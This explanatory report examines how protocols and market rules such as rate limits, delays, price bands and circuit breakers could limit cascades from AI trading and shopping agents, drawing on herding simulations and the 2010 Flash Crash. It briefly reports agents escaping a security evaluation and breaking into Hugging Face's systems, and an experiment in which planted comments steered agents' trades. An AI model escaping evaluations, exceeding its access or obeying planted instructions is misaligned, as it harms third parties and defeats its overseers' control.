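# Changes to internet protocols and market infrastructure that could limit cascading damage from autonomous agents

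## What is a cascade, and where can a protocol interrupt it?

In computing, an agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a program that trades shares by fixed rules and a shopping assistant that runs on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define agents by a loop in which the software plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. They note that chess engines and rule-based automation also follow this loop, but their study, funded by an Australian government department, covers only agents that use language models. The narrower term "AI agent" means an agent built on a language model or another learned model. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

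Agents reach shops, exchanges and one another through protocols, which are agreed rules for sending messages, orders or payments between separate systems. The most familiar is HTTP, which browsers use to request pages from websites. Trades and payments also pass through market infrastructure: the exchanges where buyers and sellers meet, the clearing houses that guarantee their trades, and the payment systems that move the money.

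A cascade is a failure that grows because each action or fault triggers others. Engineers and regulators have long designed shared systems with rules against cascades. For example, stock exchanges pause trading after prices fall steeply, and internet software waits before repeating a failed request. It is less clear whether such rules would work as well on AI agents, partly because, as Reid and colleagues note, a small change in the wording of a language model's instructions can change its output.

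### How agents affect each other without communicating

Suppose a thousand offices each use an agent to buy coffee from the cheapest seller. Seller A cuts its price from $20 a bag to $18, and within minutes most of the agents move their orders to A. As A's stock runs down, its pricing software raises the price to $23. The agents then move to seller B, still at $20, where the same thing happens. The agents affect each other without exchanging messages, because each order helps move the price that the other agents read next.

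A shared server can link agents in the same way, because when one agent's requests slow the server, other agents may repeat theirs. A shared software catalogue can also link them, if one agent publishes a faulty package and others use it in what they build.

In the coffee example, A's price cut reaches all the agents at once, and then each switch helps to cause further switches. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, treats the first effect as a common shock and the second as contagion. A bad update to a language model that many agents share would also be a common shock, and the monograph argues that adding more agents of the same kind would not dilute it. Protocol rules can do more about contagion, because an exchange can limit what a thousand agents do after reading the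 same price, even though it cannot keep them from reading it.

Buyer agents of this sort already exist, but they mostly browse prices. Commercetools, whose software runs online shops, reported that traffic from AI shopping agents quadrupled month on month during the sales week of late November 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*). Yet autonomous agents made less than 1% of the purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026). People still place nearly all the orders, which slows the loop.

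### How much web traffic is automated

Automated clients make about a third of web requests, according to the most recent network-wide count. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses data from the network company Cloudflare, puts the share at 35.49% for July to September 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. The newer figure is provisional. The sample is large because Cloudflare handles requests for millions of web properties, but it comes from a single company.

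Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) gives a much higher Cloudflare figure, 57.4% in June, and The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* gives nearly 58% by August. These figures are compatible with the lower one because they cover only requests for HTML pages, the main document of each web page, according to the label on Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*. A browser that opens a page for a person also requests images, scripts and style files, which many automated clients skip. This probably explains why people have the larger share of all requests. Both measures cover only the web. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* notes that the page measure leaves out streaming, apps, gaming and email.

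Neither figure is a count of agents, because most automated clients are crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk. TechnologyChecker, using Cloudflare's labels, attributes 47.62% of AI companies' crawling in the third quarter to collecting training data and 3.66% to fetching pages to answer a user's request. DataDome, a firm that detects bots for its customers, counted nearly 25 billion requests from "AI agents" in the same quarter, but two of Meta's crawlers made half of them. Browsers operated by AI agents made only 58.2 million requests in September, though that was nearly five times the August number, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). The browser counts may well be too low, because detection systems register only traffic that declares itself or matches a known signature (Fortune, 2026), and an agent that works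 through an ordinary browser may do neither.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

The branching ratio, written n, is the average number of further actions that one action directly triggers. One starting action triggers n actions, each of those triggers n more, which makes n² in the next round, and so on. While n stays below 1 the rounds shrink, and the expected total, with the starting action included, is

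1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

The formula for the expected total number of actions, S, has a short proof. The first action triggers n others on average, and each of those starts a cascade of expected size S, so S = 1 + nS, which gives S = 1/(1 − n). A ratio of 0.5 gives an average total of 2 actions, 0.8 gives 5, and 0.95 gives 20. At n = 1, each round is on average as large as the one before, and the sum has no finite value. Above 1, the rounds grow on average, and the average cascade does not die out by itself.

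Because n sits in the denominator, the same proportional cut has very different effects at different starting points.

| n | Total actions | n after a 10% cut | Total after the cut | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.450 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.720 | 3.6 | 29% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.855 | 6.9 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.891 | 9.2 | 91% |

A rule that prevents one in ten triggered actions shrinks a cascade by about two thirds when each action triggers an average of 0.95 others. In a calm system, where actions trigger few others, the same rule barely justifies the burden it imposes.

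These totals are averages, and individual cascades vary widely around them when n is near 1. If the number of actions that each action triggers varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution, then at n = 0.95 about 39% of actions trigger nothing, while the total has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 87. A system can therefore produce mostly small disturbances for a long time and still be close to the threshold.

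The formula also assumes that n stays constant and that the supply of agents never runs out. Real populations are finite, so once most of the thousand coffee agents have switched, few remain to set off, n falls, and the formula overstates the damage. The formula can also understate the damage if n rises. Nagaraj and Lee model agents that defer to their peers, and consider the case in which deference grows under stress, which would raise n during the cascade itself. Where agents differ in kind, a table of how many actions each kind triggers in every other kind replaces the single n, and the threshold depends on a property of the whole table called its spectral radius. Nagaraj and Lee use this more general version, but they call their numerical parameters illustrative and leave calibration on real data as an open problem.

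### Five ways to interrupt it

The loss from a cascade is roughly the number of actions that start it, times 1/(1 − n), times the lasting loss from each action. The time between rounds also matters because it determines how long people have to respond. Infrastructure can change these quantities in five ways: by limiting the rate of actions, adding delay, requiring identification, halting activity, or reversing it.

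A rate limit is a ceiling on how many requests or orders a sender may make in a given time. It lowers n if the system rejects the excess and the sender gives up. If the system only queues the excess, every triggered action still happens, just later, and n does not change. A rate limit also caps how many starting actions one runaway program can contribute.

Delay lengthens the time between rounds. At n = 0.95, it takes about 45 rounds for the number of actions per round to fall to a tenth of its initial level, which is 45 seconds if a round takes one second and 45 minutes if it takes one minute. The expected total is 20 actions in both cases, unless someone uses the extra time to intervene or the agents check again and find that the price has recovered. Delay can also raise n, because an agent that treats a slow response as a failed one may send its request again.

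Proof of identity helps enforce the other rules, though it doesn't directly change any of the quantities. Without it, an operator who controls a hundred network addresses can get a hundred times the permitted rate. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes a protocol that automated clients use to sign their requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature to identify the sender, then log, rate limit, allow or block it.

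A halt sets n to zero wherever it applies, for as long as it lasts. A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone when prices move past a set threshold, while a kill switch cancels one participant's open orders or actions and blocks new ones. But agents may still have the same reasons to act when the halt ends, so n can be as high as before. During the halt, they may also send their orders to a venue that is still open. Much of the debate about halts goes back to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour.

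Reversal lowers the loss each action leaves behind. An exchange can cancel erroneous trades, a bank can return a payment, and a registry (a public catalogue of downloadable software packages or agent tools) can withdraw a bad package. If the reversal comes before other agents have acted on the error, it also lowers n. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, cannot be reversed. Nagaraj and Lee offer a proof that neither detection nor reversal can work against irreversible harm, so only prevention helps. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Holding a payment before it becomes final is meant to allow that interception, so their result supports placing checks before the irreversible step more than it supports giving up on infrastructure.

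### Rules in the infrastructure and safeguards in the agent

A developer can build similar limits into the agent itself, such as a spending cap or a checkpoint at which a person must approve the next action. These limits can use better information, because the agent's own software has access to the task and the instructions, whereas an exchange or a web server receives only an order or a request. But they bind only those agents whose operators install them correctly, and even large developers sometimes fail to do so. In July 2026, according to Observer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped an internal security evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule in the infrastructure binds every sender that uses the infrastructure, including those with careless operators.

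The branching formula can be used to estimate how much a safeguard's effect depends on its coverage. Suppose n = 0.95 and a safeguard halves the number of further actions that an agent's actions trigger. If every agent is subject to it, n falls to 0.475 and the average cascade shrinks from 20 actions to 1.9. If only careful operators install it, and their agents trigger a tenth of the further actions, n falls to 0.9025 and the average cascade is still about 10 actions.

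Careful operators also have a weak incentive to invest in more safety, because much of the benefit goes to others. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, firms linked by contagion underinvest in prevention, and the shortfall grows with the damage each could pass on. Reid and colleagues, writing about governance, argue that an organisation can fix a system alone if it runs every agent in it. Once its agents interact with strangers' agents on the open internet, some failures are beyond any single organisation's controls, and the remedies shift towards shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

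Because an infrastructure rule applies widely, a bad one also does widespread harm. A server that cannot distinguish a faulty agent's thousandth request from a useful one will refuse both, and a limit on one exchange does not restrict trading elsewhere.

### Kinds of evidence

The best evidence on such rules comes from natural experiments, in which a rule applies to some shares, venues or users but not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Those not covered show roughly what would have happened without the rule.

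Before-and-after comparisons are weaker because they mix the effect being measured with the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. For example, the automated share of traffic in Cloudflare's data rose by about two percentage points on 24 September 2026 and stayed there. TechnologyChecker found an increase on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and concluded that a change in what Cloudflare classifies as automated was a more likely cause than a sudden increase in bots.

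Simulations rank below both. A researcher can push a simulated market past n = 1, which no regulator would do to a real market, and can test rules that nobody has adopted. But the researcher either writes the simulated traders' behaviour or gets it from a particular language model, and real traders may behave differently. Untested proposals rank last. A technical specification or a mathematical argument can show that a rule is coherent and where it would act, but it can show little about how well the rule would work in practice.

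The strength of evidence is separate from its relevance to AI agents. A natural experiment on trading algorithms can establish how a delay affected those algorithms, while a rough simulation may be the only work on agents that use language models. Mechanical effects carry over best. For example, an exchange that rejects orders above a certain size will reject them whatever kind of software sent them. The sender may then wait, split the order or go to another exchange, and findings from older software are a poor guide to which of these an AI agent would do.

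## Do AI agents act alike enough to set off a cascade?

Many AI agents run on the same few language models, so agents working for unconnected people or firms may read the same news and reach the same decision. In a market, this becomes dangerous when enough of them send orders in the same direction at nearly the same moment and too few other traders take the opposite side. If the agents all sell, the result is a common shock, which becomes a cascade if the lower price makes agents sell again.

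In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden warned that agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in stressed markets, especially if their objectives drifted from their original goals. But she added that trading firms had so far given autonomous AI mainly operational work that carries less risk, such as research. She based this on a review of practitioners' views rather than order data. Language models already guide some investment. Lopez Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* lists strategies based on them with some tens of millions under management, which is very little by industry standards. Because these uses are still limited, most of the evidence comes from experiments.

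### Agents in a simulated run

In a run, investors withdraw their money partly because they expect others to withdraw. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper in the European Central Bank's series, simulated a run on a mutual fund with 50 investors. Twenty of them never leave. The other 30 are software agents, and each either redeems its share for a certain payment of 1 or stays. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

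2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling in a hurry, since the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor should therefore stay if most others will stay and leave if most will leave. The same is true for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range redeeming is always better, and above it staying is.

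Anand and colleagues filled the game's 30 places with one kind of agent, then with another. The first kind used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. These agents practised for 500,000 rounds. The second kind were copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each copy read the same description of the game and decided without practice.

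The Q-learning agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. When the investments were changed to pay 2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing, which leaves the average payoff the same, the agents redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying is better whatever the others do. A payoff of zero lowers an agent's estimate of the value of staying. The agent then stays less often, so it rarely gets the good payoffs that would correct the estimate.

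The language-model agents did not do this. Outside the middle range they all made the right choice, and the risk of a zero payoff barely affected them. Within the middle range they disagreed, even though they were copies of one model with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero. Some expected the other agents to stay, some expected them to leave, and some assumed that either was equally likely.

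The agents stopped disagreeing over how to reason when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. All 30 then adopted the same kind of rule: redeem if the estimate falls below a cutoff. In one run at θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed. Had they all received the same estimate while believing it to be private, they would all have made the same choice. This could happen to agents that buy data from the same supplier.

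### Do language models follow the crowd?

Some of the best evidence against this worry comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve's staff. The paper uses language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. An asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and chooses to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader herds if it ignores its own signal and follows the majority.

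In the first version of the game, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed. In the second, the dealer who sets the price thinks the value probably hasn't changed, so the price reacts slowly to trades. Earlier trades then contain information that the price does not yet reflect, so traders can profit from herding.

Hansen and Lee simulated 32 traders by averaging the responses of four models. Their update, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), gives the results for each model, but it is not an independent replication. The table shows how often traders fully followed their own signals.

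| Trader | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Financial professionals | 46% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 100% |
| Nova Pro | 38% | 89% |
| Average of the four models | 61% | 97% |

The models did not herd in either version. When they ignored their signals, they traded against the majority. Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of such models might lead to fewer price bubbles.

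This is evidence against copying, but agents can act alike without copying each other. In the second version, three of the four models followed their signals in every decision. Signals in the game are private, so two traders who both follow their signals can place opposite orders. If the signal were a news story that every agent reads, following it would lead them all to place the same order. Hansen and Lee say they do not focus on the effect of many firms using the same model.

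The absence of herding also depended on the instructions. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit in the second version, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0 in the game's currency. Hansen and Lee regard this guidance as a stand-in for the tuning a financial firm would probably do. Agents in real markets may therefore herd more than the untuned models did.

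### How similar are different models?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) directly measured how similarly AI models trade. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then calculated how strongly the remainders were correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models.

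The correlation was higher in pairs of more capable models, and general ability accounted for about half of the variation between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. A regulator who asked firms to buy from different suppliers might therefore get less variety than expected.

The effect of correlation on a large population follows from a standard formula. If N agents have remainders with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

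σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

The first term shrinks as N grows, because independent errors cancel, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 no matter how many are averaged. Even a million such agents would average out their errors only about as well as two independent ones.

There are two reasons to treat the estimate with caution. First, the remainders include each model's response to the trend and to the analysts, so some of the correlation may come from capable models using the same information sensibly. Second, the 21 pairs involve only seven models, so they are not independent observations, which makes the statistical tests look stronger than they are.

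Ross and colleagues also tested three language models, one at a time, in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed these changes more closely as language models replaced more of the random traders, so similar behaviour made the price more accurate.

The result reversed when every agent read eight comments per round claiming that the fair-value figure was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measures whether agents obey planted instructions, which is both a security problem and a market problem.

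### What the results depend on

Small changes in wording can affect how language models trade. In the fund simulation, Anand and colleagues found fewer redemptions when they described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund or investors. Hansen and Lee labelled the private signals with colours. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. With the colours swapped, this fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models traded against their signals.

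The mix of models matters too. In the first version of the herding game, Llama 3 followed its signals more than twice as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the average of 61% describes neither model. Anand and colleagues used one language model and left mixed populations to later research. The models in the herding game are also much less capable than current ones. If similarity rises with ability, as Ross and colleagues found, these results may understate how alike current models act.

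None of the agents in these experiments could lose real money. Hansen and Lee told the models that each unit of profit was worth a million pounds, which changed little, but a model does not receive the money and may not respond as a firm would. A firm with a losing agent can rewrite its instructions, replace its model or turn it off, and rivals can learn to trade against the agent's habits. These changes could make agents react less alike, or more alike if firms all copy the most profitable agent.

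### How a shared model could spread failures

Nagaraj and Lee separate common shocks from contagion in their August 2026 monograph. They model agents that share a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. They measure the common shock by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Lee also co-wrote the herding study.

Suppose that each of a thousand agents fails on 1% of days. If they fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and rarely more than twenty. If a fault in the model they share makes them all fail together, all thousand fail on one day in a hundred and none fail on the other days. The average is ten a day in both cases, but the shared fault makes every agent fail at once, however many there are.

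In the monograph, failures spread through a network in which some agents depend on others. A failure dies out if the branching ratio, the average number of other agents each failed agent brings down, is below one. Cutting links between groups of agents lowers this ratio. Using different models lowers it only if a fault in one model does not affect another. Suppose the ratio is 1.2 and the agents are split evenly and at random between two models. If the fault affects only one model, the ratio drops to 0.6 and the failure dies out, but if it affects both, the ratio stays at 1.2.

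Nagaraj and Lee describe another route, in which a compromised agent persuades others to act on false information. Cutting technical links is not enough to stop this if the agents still trust each other's messages.

The claim that adding more agents cannot dilute the risk assumes that agents sharing a model fail together. That is plausible for a bad update but less so for trading decisions, since identical copies of R1 disagreed in the fund simulation. Nagaraj and Lee's main recommendation, to limit dependence on any single model, also assumes that different models fail separately, and the results of Ross and colleagues cast some doubt on that. Using different models would do little to help if they all treated the same false news story as true. The monograph also assumes that agents defer more to their peers under stress, which none of these experiments tested.

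### Evidence from real money

The largest test with real money took place in a market built for the purpose and run by the researchers' own company. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded 12 novelty cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days. Users supplied the money and chose each agent's strategy and settings, but only the agents could make ordinary trades. All the agents ran on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with the same prompt template.

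On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, without communicating with each other. Each purchase raised the trading volume and price momentum that later agents read, much as in the coffee example. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. The largest had 438 sales.

Chance could explain the second count. The agents' roughly 300,000 recorded actions, including purchases, average about eight per token every ten minutes, so a busy period could produce ten sales without any agent reacting to another. The rush on the third day is harder to explain by chance, but people also rush into such tokens. Barton and colleagues do not isolate a cause, though they think the shared model, prompts and market data probably amplified the effect.

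They also report that 92.9% of trades fell in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. They attribute this to differences in users' settings, strategies and existing holdings, which suggests that agents running on the same model can still trade in opposite directions if their users want different things. But this measure is a weak test of balance, because it would count a period with 400 sales and one purchase.

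The shared prompt could act as a common shock. In a trial before the launch, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours for a token whose price had crashed, although its holders were due a payout. The prompt had presented the crash more prominently than the payout. After the researchers put the payout first, the share of money that agents invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. Firms that use different models but buy the same trading software could share this kind of fault.

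Joint action is not limited to markets, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### What nobody has measured

In simulations, language models have sometimes agreed closely and sometimes disagreed unexpectedly, and one small market saw a rush of real purchases. Neither the simulations nor that market shows how AI agents affect ordinary exchanges. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, notes a lack of studies on how these traders collectively affect markets at scale. The missing figures include the share of orders that AI agents place, how often they trade on the same side within seconds of each other, and how many further trades each of their trades triggers.

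Another simulation, *Project Logos* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with others that follow fixed rules. The project's poster lists plans to identify what drives correlated behaviour, examine whether stress amplifies it, and explore interventions. BIS announced the project in June without results and lists it as ongoing.

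The project may help explain why agents act alike, but measuring how often this happens in real markets would require records that link orders to the models behind them. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on the types of AI that market participants use. They also recommend safeguards, such as trading halts, that work whatever type of AI is trading.

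## Does halting a market stop a crash?

A trading halt keeps trades from triggering further trades, but only while it lasts. It can stop a crash only if, during the halt, new buyers arrive, sellers discover that a price was wrong, or software that was reacting to the last minute of trading has no recent trades left to react to. The best-known halt that seems to have worked this way lasted five seconds.

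### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on May 6, 2010 because of the European debt crisis. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares, wrote the main official account of the crash that day, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall.

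The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many, with people placing some of the orders.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second and rarely holds much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Their trading raised the market's volume, and the program sold faster when volume rose. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Total volume in those seconds was therefore about 55,000 contracts, which could add 9% of that number, or roughly 5,000 contracts, to the program's target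 for a minute.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. By then the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the standing orders to buy were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how the safeguard worked. Traders often leave stop orders, which become orders to sell once the price falls to a set level. If a chain of stop orders threatened to move the E-mini more than six index points, or about half a percent, the exchange's system paused trading. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a single reopening price by auction, as it did at the start of each trading day, and resumed normal trading.

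Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the original seller, the fund company's program, kept selling until about 2:51.

Many individual shares kept falling. Many market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, used trading software that had paused automatically when prices dropped. Some returned with worse prices, and others left the market. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in certain shares, but orders went to other exchanges with few buyers. According to CME Group's account of the day, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had resumed. Over 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

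The firms' own pauses protected each firm but hurt the market, because so many buyers left at once. The futures pause stopped both buyers and sellers, then let them all resume trading at the same time. AI agents with built-in limits could hurt the market as the firms' pauses did if a price fall caused all of them to stop buying at once.

### Did the pause cause the recovery?

The CFTC and SEC took the futures pause to show that a halt can give traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. The rebound began within seconds, which is consistent with their view. But nobody can observe what prices would have done without the pause. The safeguard acts only after an unusually fast fall, and a fast fall caused by a temporary shortage of buyers tends to reverse even without a halt. A price that has dropped 5% in five minutes also attracts buyers.

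Kirilenko and colleagues provide some support for the official explanation. Using records of every account that traded the E-mini, they found that high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 on sale. High-frequency traders' holdings also moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. The recovery therefore probably needed buyers from outside this group, and a pause gives slower buyers time to send orders. Yet five seconds is too short for most people to judge whether a 5% fall makes sense. If the pause helped, it was probably by letting software replace its orders and gathering those orders into one auction.

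Accounts also differ on what started the crash. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the fund company never sent orders that would trade immediately, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders did. Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that traders may have stopped keeping the E-mini's price in line with that of a fund that tracks the same index. If so, the return of those traders could explain part of the recovery.

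### Price bands for single shares

US regulators first responded with a rule that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% in five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule. They block trades at extreme prices but let trading continue at other prices.

The LULD ("limit up, limit down") Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the current price bands. Each share has a reference price, normally the average price of its trades over the last five minutes. The bands lie 5% above and below the reference price for shares above $3 in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large companies, and 10% above and below it for most other shares above $3. The 5% bands double in width for the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

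Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $50. Its bands are then

$50 ± 0.05 × $50 = $47.50 and $52.50.

A mistaken order to sell at $40 cannot trade at $40, because the exchanges must prevent trades below $47.50. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $47.50, the share enters a "limit state". Trading pauses for five minutes unless, within 15 seconds, someone buys the shares on offer or the seller cancels. The same happens in reverse if the highest bid rises to $52.50.

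The bands move with the reference price, which changes after 30 seconds only if the new average is at least 1% away from the old one. If the average falls to $49.60, the bands stay where they are, but if it falls to $49.40, they move to $46.93 and $51.87.

As a result, the rule catches sudden falls but not gradual ones. If a share falls steadily by 1% a minute, its price stays only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, because the average lags by about two and a half minutes. The delay in updating the reference price widens this gap slightly, but not to the 5% limit, so the share could lose a tenth of its value in ten minutes without a pause.

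The LULD Plan Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges, counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025. About one limit state in nine led to a pause, so the 15-second wait probably prevented many unnecessary pauses. There were about 43 pauses per trading day, nearly all in smaller companies' shares or in funds. The thousand or so largest companies together had about one pause every two or three days. The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment, but these counts do not show how far prices would have fallen without the bands.

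### Market-wide and overnight rules

The US introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. They did not halt trading on 6 May 2010 because the market did not fall far enough. Regulators then lowered the thresholds and based them on the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close. The table shows the thresholds in force since 2013 alongside the rules for single shares.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
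|---|---|---|
| Daytime price band, large company | Quotes stay at the band, 5% from the reference price, for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause in that share |
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% | 15-minute halt in all shares |
| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | 15-minute halt in all shares |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Overnight price band | Price reaches a band 20% from fixed reference prices | No trades beyond the band, but no automatic pause |

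Levels 1 and 2 apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can halt the market only once a day.

Five US exchanges plan to start trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on 6 December 2026. Smaller trading venues already operate overnight, and Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) cites an SEC staff estimate that overnight trading makes up about 0.9% of share volume, though it grew 359% in a year. With so few orders, a modest sale can move the price a long way. Automated traders could matter more overnight, when fewer people are at their desks.

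The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets fixed price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of two prices: the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The upper band is 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $50 and its last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. is at $48, it can trade between $38.40 and $60 overnight. The share's main exchange can halt trading if orders keep arriving outside the bands, and the halt lasts for the rest of the night.

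Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), a letter asking the SEC to approve the rule, gives the exchanges' reasoning. They accepted that fixed bands might keep prices from reflecting real news, but they considered bad trades in a thin market the greater risk. They plan to collect data and later propose bands that move, as the daytime ones do. MEMX, one of the five exchanges, had questioned in *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* (2025) whether halts help when the bands are fixed. A short pause would not move a fixed band, so the share's price could return to the same limit as soon as trading resumed.

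### 24 August 2015: many halts at once

The first severe test of the price bands came when US shares opened sharply lower after a sell-off in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of assets and trade like shares. Most of the halts were in ETFs.

An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because trading firms profit from any gap. If the ETF becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares had not opened or were paused, so firms could not make the offsetting sale or be confident of the ETF's value. One large ETF that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell about 26%, although the index had fallen only about 5%.

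Many buyers had also withdrawn, and investors had left orders to sell at any price, so the halts were only one cause. But they exposed a weakness in rules that treat each share separately, because a five-minute pause that makes sense for one company can remove information that traders need to price hundreds of funds.

When trading resumed, some securities had few buyers, reached a new price band and paused again. The exchanges later changed the rules to make other venues wait until a share's main exchange reopens it, and to let the reopening auction run longer when buy and sell orders are badly unbalanced.

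### China, January 2016: a rule withdrawn within days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell past both thresholds. On 7 January it did so again within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

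The two thresholds were so close that the first halt served as a warning of the second. After trading resumed, investors could not sell until the next day if the market fell another two percentage points. On 7 January, that fall took only a couple of minutes. China's securities regulator acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which traders sell sooner because a halt is near.

Investors also had other reasons to sell. China's currency was falling, economic data were weak, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire. Share prices kept falling after the rule ended, and the Shanghai Composite index lost more than a fifth of its value in January. The episode is stronger evidence against placing two thresholds so close together than against market-wide halts in general.

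### March 2020: four halts in the United States

As the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered the level 1 halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. On 16 March this happened within seconds of the opening. The index never reached the 13% threshold.

| Date | S&P 500 when the halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | −7% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | −7% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | −7% | −12.0% |
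| 18 March | −7% | −5.2% |

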